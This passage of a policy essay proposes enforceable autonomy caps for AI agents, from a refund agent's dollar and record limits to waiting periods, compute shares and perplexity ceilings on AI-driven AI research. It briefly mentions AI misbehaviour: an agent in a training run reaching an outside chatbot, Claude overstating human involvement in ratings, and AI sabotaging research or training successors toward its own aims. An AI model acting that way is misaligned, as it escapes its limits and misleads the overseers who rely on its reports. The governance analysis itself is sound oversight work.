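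A shop that lets its agent refund $50 and one that lets its agent refund $50,000 could both claim to follow the framework. The framework is a good checklist for writing a cap, but an inspector couldn't enforce it as written.

### A table that sets the supervision

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can turn these factors into a table. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

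| Tier | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible (60% of requests) | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample "biweekly" |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible (30%) | Diagnosing failed connections between programs | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| High severity, hard to reverse (10%) | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

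A table like this saves engineers' attention, because 60% of requests don't need an engineer. Engineers approve the agent's fixes for another 30% and handle the last 10% themselves. An inspector can also check compliance easily, for example by picking a software release from the log and confirming that a person carried it out.

The table is reliable only if its labels are accurate. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can read the victim's email before anyone notices. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. "Biweekly" is also a poor counting period because it can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

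Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, varies both when approval is needed and how long it lasts. Approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval of a shell command can last for the whole project. This seems the wrong way round, because a shell command can do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly makes up for this by having the agent ask again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones.

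Like any limit that judges actions one at a time, a table needs a cumulative limit beside it.

### One budget for everything

A single budget adds all kinds of risk into one number, as Sahoo's irreversibility budget does for actions that nobody can take back. Bhati proposes a broader "agentic autonomy budget" for software development, which covers money, failures and people's time. It compares whole plans for a task instead of keeping a running total:

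score of a plan = expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The company picks the plan with the highest score among those that meet its mandatory security and policy constraints. It also chooses the weights λ, μ and ν, which set how much each item counts.

Suppose the shop has a backlog of 300 refunds, and clearing it is worth $3,000. If the agent works alone, it uses $30 of computing and probably issues $900 in wrong refunds. If a clerk checks the larger refunds, the wrong ones fall to $200, but the clerk spends five hours on them at $30 an hour. With λ and μ both set to 1, the scores are

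- agent alone: $3,000 − $30 − $900 = $2,070
- agent with clerk: $3,000 − $30 − $200 − $150 = $2,620.

The clerk is worth the expense. But if the manager sets μ to 0.1, so that losses count for a tenth as much, the scores become $2,880 and $2,800, and the agent works alone even though nothing about it has changed. A company can sensibly use the formula to plan its work, but a regulator who relied on it would let the company choose the result. Bhati presents the formula as a proposal that still needs testing.

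A company can avoid this kind of trade-off by keeping several budgets. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, sets separate ceilings for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. An agent that finishes early can't trade the time it saved for extra risk. Separate ceilings form a list of conditions, which is the best basis for a cap because an inspector can check each line alone. The company can use a table to decide which lines need a person's approval, and a formula like Bhati's to choose among plans that already comply.

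### A rule for the refund agent

For the shop, a combined rule might read:

> The retailer's customer-service agents may look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. The retailer's systems must refuse every other action. All limits apply to the agents' combined actions, including those of agents that other agents start. A refund may not exceed $200 or the price of the order, and must go to the card used for the order. Refunds may total no more than $5,000 between one review and the next. The agents' login may open one customer's record at a time and no more than 500 records in any 24 hours. The database must refuse exports. An employee, logged in under their own name, must approve any refund outside the refund limits and any email to an address that is not on the order. The payment or email system must hold the refund or email until it is approved. In a review at least once every 24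 hours, a named employee must compare 20 randomly chosen refunds, or all of them if there are fewer, with the orders and decide whether the agents may continue. Without that decision, the payment system must refuse all refunds. The retailer must keep the logs for two years and owes a fine for every action that breaks a limit.

The agents can refund at most $5,000 without a person's approval, and they can read at most 500 of the 40,000 customer records a day. Without the limit on records, an agent that can't export the table could still copy it one customer at a time. The agents also can't change email addresses, so a stranger can't use an agent to redirect an order's details.

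The review is now daily instead of every 30 minutes, because the cumulative limit caps the loss between reviews. The employee has fewer reviews to do and more reason to take each one seriously. At the shop's usual 20 refunds a day, the employee would check every refund.

A payroll agent in IMDA's framework has a similar combination of limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, signs a credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details.

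An inspector can test most of the shop's rule in an afternoon by requesting a $201 refund, trying to export the customer table and opening a 501st record. She should also ask for proof that the limits cause the refusals. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a defect in its own software where everything an operator could inspect looked correct, but nothing enforced the limit. It recommends asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement. At the shop, an engineer could switch off the $5,000 check in a test copy of the payment system and rerun the tests, and if they all still pass, none of them tests the check.

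### False precision, loopholes and ageing numbers

A rule can be precise even if the estimate behind it is rough. The $60,000 figure is a worst case, because it assumes that every refund is wrong and as large as possible. Nobody can show that $5,000 is safe and $5,100 isn't, but the shop can choose $5,000 because that is what it can afford to lose in a day. A critic can then argue for $2,000, which is easier than arguing with a word like "appropriate".

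The objection that complicated rules hide loopholes is harder to answer. Somebody has to check that no limit undoes another. Five limits make 10 pairs to check, and ten limits make 45. Without its opening paragraph, the shop's rule would let an agent send out a thousand free replacement kettles, since a kettle is neither a refund nor a customer record. The rule therefore lists what the agents may do and has the systems refuse everything else. Extra limits also block more legitimate work. If each of five limits wrongly stops 1% of jobs, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly stop nearly 5%. So a limit is worth adding only if it covers harm that the others miss.

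Limits on time also become outdated sooner than limits on the harm itself, because a faster model can do more damage in the same period. If a new version of the agent can issue 25 refunds a minute, the possible loss under the 30-minute review rises from $60,000 to $150,000. Under the cumulative limit, the possible loss stays at $5,000, and the agent reaches the limit after one minute instead of two and a half. Limits on harm still need revision when prices rise or the business grows, so a law could leave the figures to a schedule that the regulator updates every year.

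### Limits that move with the evidence

A fixed limit applies equally to a new agent and one with a long clean record. Several proposals would instead give an agent more authority as evidence of safe operation builds up. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires both evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), permissions last only while the agent meets set measures of trust.

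It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because cutting the limit by mistake delays some refunds, while raising it by mistake can cost the shop thousands of dollars.

The evidence may come from the agent that benefits from it. If the shop's agent reports its own error rate, it has partial control over its own limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore lets an agent request more authority, but not judge whether the evidence is sufficient or change its own ceiling. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that performance should move a limit only beneath a ceiling that no performance can move:

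active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the authority that appears in both of the sets it joins. The shop could start the agent's limit at $1,000 between reviews and raise it to $2,500 and then $5,000 as its record improves, but not to $10,000, however good the record is. The ceiling matters because a clean record shows competence only in ordinary cases, and the agent may still fail to resist an attacker it hasn't met.

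Good evidence also takes time to collect. If reviewers find no mistakes in 1,000 refunds, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 0.3%, assuming future refunds resemble past ones. At 20 refunds a day, it takes 50 days to reach 1,000.

A developer may replace an agent's model after the agent has been granted authority. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the changes that leave it in force. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent requests nothing new. Such changes could include a new model, a new tool, an extra subagent, or a move from drafting emails to sending them.

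If every update sent the agent back to $1,000, it might never reach the higher limits. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as a reworded prompt, and a full one for material changes, such as a new model. The shop could also run the new model on its last 1,000 refund requests with payments switched off and have employees compare its decisions with the correct ones. That would produce evidence in days instead of weeks, although it wouldn't test how the new model handles a customer who argues back.

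## Limits on agents that do AI research

The shop's combined rule works because dollars and customer records account for most of the harm its agent can do. An agent that does AI research could obey every limit in that rule and still add to a serious risk. AI may speed up AI development until people can no longer check what they are building. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, because each model helps to build a better one.

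### Twenty improvements a day

Suppose an AI company runs 1,000 agents that look for ways to train its next model more cheaply. Each agent changes a few lines of the training code, tests the change on a small model, and keeps it if it helps. A test costs $5 in computing, and one command undoes the change. Each agent runs ten tests a day, and one test in 500 makes training 0.1% more efficient, so the company gets 20 improvements a day. If they all compound, efficiency doubles in 35 days:

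1.001^(20 × 35) ≈ 2.01

A real company would progress more slowly, because real improvements overlap and get harder to find. The company's researchers can properly understand only five changes a day, so after 35 days the training code contains 525 changes that nobody has understood. One of them might make the next model's reasoning harder to monitor.

| Unit | A typical limit | Effect on these agents |
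|---|---|---|
| Running time | 60 minutes per agent | None if each test is shorter. A cap on all the agents' hours combined would slow them until a faster model arrived. |
| Class of action | Approval for payments, deletions and publication | None, because the agents only edit and run code. A ban on work on the next model would stop them, if somebody can tell which work that is. |
| Reversibility | Approval for anything nobody can undo | None, because one command undoes each change. |
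| Money | No payments | None. A cap on the computing bill would slow them. |
| System access | Only the company's research computers | None, because the tests run there. Closing those computers to the newest model would keep it out of the work. |

Requiring an agent's actions to be reversible becomes much less effective as a limit when the agent does AI research. The company could remove all 700 improvements in an afternoon, but its researchers would still know which ones had worked. Limits on computing weaken least, because every test needs chips. If the company could spend only $5,000 a day on tests instead of $50,000, the agents would find two improvements a day, and the researchers would have time to read both.

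Companies have a commercial reason to remove the human check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Automating the review would speed up the work, but people would know even less about what had changed.

### How much AI speeds up the work

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident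 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that training is only one use of computing. AI companies have also greatly increased the computing they use to run models, which do much of the research.

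This uncertainty is a problem for any rule that directly limits the speed of progress. Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A court would struggle to settle that disagreement while reasonable methods give estimates both above and below a twofold speedup.

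### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures autonomy rather than speed, sorting the company's AI research by how far Claude has automated it. At the level Anthropic labels AL4, Claude "leads" the work while people supervise. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of work Claude leads had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Leading a piece of work is different from doing it alone. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, but METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

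A law might say that AI may lead no more than 25% of a company's research. One objection is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings used to measure this share. Claude sometimes overstated human involvement in Anthropic's earlier study of agents, and the same mistake here would make AI's share look too low. Outside raters could check a random sample, but if they rated 200 pieces of work without mistakes and found a share of 26%, the true share could still be anywhere from about 20% to 32%. They would need to rate about 2,000 pieces to get within two points.

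The company also decides what counts as one piece of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 projects and the company adds 160 trivial projects led by people, Claude's share drops from 26% to 10% even though Claude does the same work. The share can also be low while progress is very fast. In the example of the 1,000 agents, a rater could say that the researchers lead all the work because they chose its aim.

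The index is still worth publishing, because a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a good reason to look more closely. A regulator could use it to decide when to send in auditors, but it would be a poor basis for fines.

### What the current proposals limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three ways to slow AI development. Input limits reduce the resources that go into it, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. The main proposals of late 2026 differ in what they limit and in who could check them:

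| Proposal | What it limits | What could show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a new model works on its successors | Autonomy: what one model may do, for a time | Login records of the research computers |
| Only models above a certain age may do AI research | Autonomy: which models may do it | The same records, plus the date each model's training ended |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety work | Inputs | Records of how the company uses its chips |
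| A ceiling on perplexity and other test scores | Capability | Tests that an outsider runs on the model |

### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after it finishes training such a model, Anthropic will not use the model to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

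A 14-day wait before each model can help build the next limits the loop to 26 rounds a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. No company today trains frontier models anywhere near 26 times a year, so a 14-day wait would mainly restrict a loop much faster than the present one.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much a wait would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

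Anthropic also announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's forecasting model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The delay is short because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Postponing pretraining by six weeks slows progress less than keeping each new model out of research for two weeks.

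Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by splitting a large improvement into several small ones. Suppose the law sets the threshold at 5 points on an agreed index, and a company trains four versions, each 2 points better than the last. None would have to wait, though the fourth is 8 points better than the model the company started with. The rule should therefore compare each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait. The third version, 6 points ahead, would then have to wait.

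Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to the 14 days. That is a fair criticism of the voluntary commitment, but a legal requirement would be quite easy to check. The company would give each model its own login to the research computers, and an auditor would try to use the new model's login on day ten. Every code change would also need the name of the model that wrote it, so that an employee couldn't paste in the new model's work.

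### Older models and shares of computing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a longer wait than 90 days. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its own aims.

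A limit on a model's age requires a date rather than a judgement about what counts as "significantly greater". Companies keep adjusting models after the main training, so the law should measure age from the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Otherwise, a company could keep improving a model that officially finished training a year ago. Even under this rule, a company could still put an old model in a better harness.

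Lifland and colleagues' alternative is to set minimum shares for two uses of a company's computing. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. A company with 100,000 chips could use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable, though the safety research might also improve them.

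Leicht observes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem to him fairly easy to game. For example, a company could sell computing to a sister company that does AI research and count it as an outside customer. Limiting research to a share of the company's chips also doesn't limit the total. If the company doubles its chips, it can use 10,000 for research instead of 5,000 without breaking the rule. More efficient methods also get more progress out of every chip.

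As a partial answer, Lifland and colleagues want the government to also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress is still too fast. Auditors with extensive access would check how the company used its chips. Combining the shares with capability tests is probably better than using either alone, since the shares are easy to count and the tests show whether they slow progress enough.

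### Perplexity as a ceiling

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting the capability of AI models. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later proposed common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each set level, and the tests for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

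The measure OpenAI favours, together with other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next token a probability. Over a test text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to Exame, OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The formula uses natural logarithms, so these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know which ones. He isn't proposing that range as the ceiling.

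Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that changes gradually, but it has serious gaps as a legal limit. OpenAI calculated its values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and companies' values are hard to compare because each uses different data. When OpenAI's proposal became public, Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company at the ceiling could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put all its effort into reasoning.

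An agency could solve the comparison problem by keeping a secret test text and measuring loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. That would not solve the problem with reasoning, so the agency would have to rely mainly on the other tests. A ceiling on capability also applies regardless of how closely people supervise the model, so it supplements an autonomy cap. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it and what role governments would have.

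### OpenAI's pause on tools

In September 2026, OpenAI applied a much stricter limit to itself. After an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools, which amounts to an autonomy cap of zero tool calls.

A limit of zero tool calls is the easiest to enforce because nobody has to add up calls across several copies of an agent or decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, and a single call in the log proves a violation. But OpenAI decided which models were its "most capable", and it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. An outside inspector could have confirmed that the tools were off but would have had no say in when OpenAI turned them back on.

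By the start of December, OpenAI was describing its pause in training and evaluation in the past tense and saying it had hurt the company's competitive position. It is unclear whether, or when, the company lifted every part of the pause, including the part that covered tools. OpenAI's researchers were running many agents by mid-October, so the pause didn't stop all use of them for long. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a separate two-week break in August, which covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

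### Auditors inside AI companies

Nearly all of these limits depend on records that only the company has. Amodei wants the law to require "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with some evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the commitment excellent but says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

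METR's assessment, which Anthropic arranged separately, shows the same difficulty. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and used it to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on removed material, but readers have to trust its judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

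His argument is reasonable for a public report, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator. For a cap, the public needs only the result, such as "the new model made no changes to the training code for 90 days". The auditor could give the regulator the full evidence in confidence, and the regulator should choose and pay the auditor.

Auditors can check a date or a number of chips more reliably than they can estimate risk. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month (about 11% per year), as estimated by outside assessors. They admit that such estimates are subjective, and two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten.

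### Safety research and capability research

Anthropic's waiting period exempts work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), security and safety. The exemption makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. However, Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and the same work often serves both exempt and non-exempt purposes.

Suppose an agent doing safety research develops a way to detect reward hacking. If the company then uses the detector to clean up its training tasks, the next model also learns the real tasks better. Hyperdimensional notes that research on alignment and on how models work internally can improve capabilities.

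The exempt work can also be substantial. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. Models that good at safety research can probably also do a good deal of capability research.

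An inspector can't determine a researcher's purpose from a log. Lifland and colleagues avoid having to judge purpose for their 25% share by requiring the company to publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company has less reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors get the results. But if the published work does include useful capability methods, everyone gets them, which is the danger McCandlish gave as a reason for redacting METR's report.

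For a waiting period, the rule could instead follow where the results go:

> During the wait, a new model may do safety research, but nothing it produces may enter the code or data used to train a frontier model unless an outside evaluator has approved it.

The agent could build its detector immediately and use it to monitor models already at work. It would need approval to use the detector to clean up the next model's training tasks, or would have to wait. An evaluator could check this by tracing changes to the training code. The rule would delay some improvements that make the next model safer, and a researcher could still remember the agent's idea and write it up as her own. But it would at least let the evaluator rely on records instead of judging the purpose of the work.

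### The dispute over slowing down

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for limits want protection from competitors. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar charge in comments reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also argues that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the officials with power over AI.

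The charge applies more to some limits than others. A risk report that takes fifty lawyers to write favours large companies. A 90-day wait for models that advance the frontier mainly affects the leading companies, and would never apply to a start-up that makes videos. Fixed dates also give officials less discretion than a power to block models they consider dangerous. Amodei wants the government to have that power, but subject to a defined administrative process. The two sides may be closer than they seem on limits to inputs, since Leicht reads Sacks as preferring that companies use more computing for products and less for a potentially uncontrollable process.

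Ball supports embedded evaluators and keeping people in control, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He distinguishes "strong recursion", where a technology plans and builds its own successor, from "weak recursion", where it is one of the inputs, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. A waiting period fits this distinction fairly well because it slows the use of AI to improve AI without banning it. But people lose track of the changes even in the example of the 1,000 agents, which shows only weak recursion because people chose the aim.

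Others, including Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, think that slowing down isn't enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

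ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would keep its pace if American AI slowed. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from. Limits on computing or on AI's role in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes a wait of a few months easier to defend than a pause of several years.

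An American law also faces a president who opposes such limits. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would have trouble getting that many, although four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.
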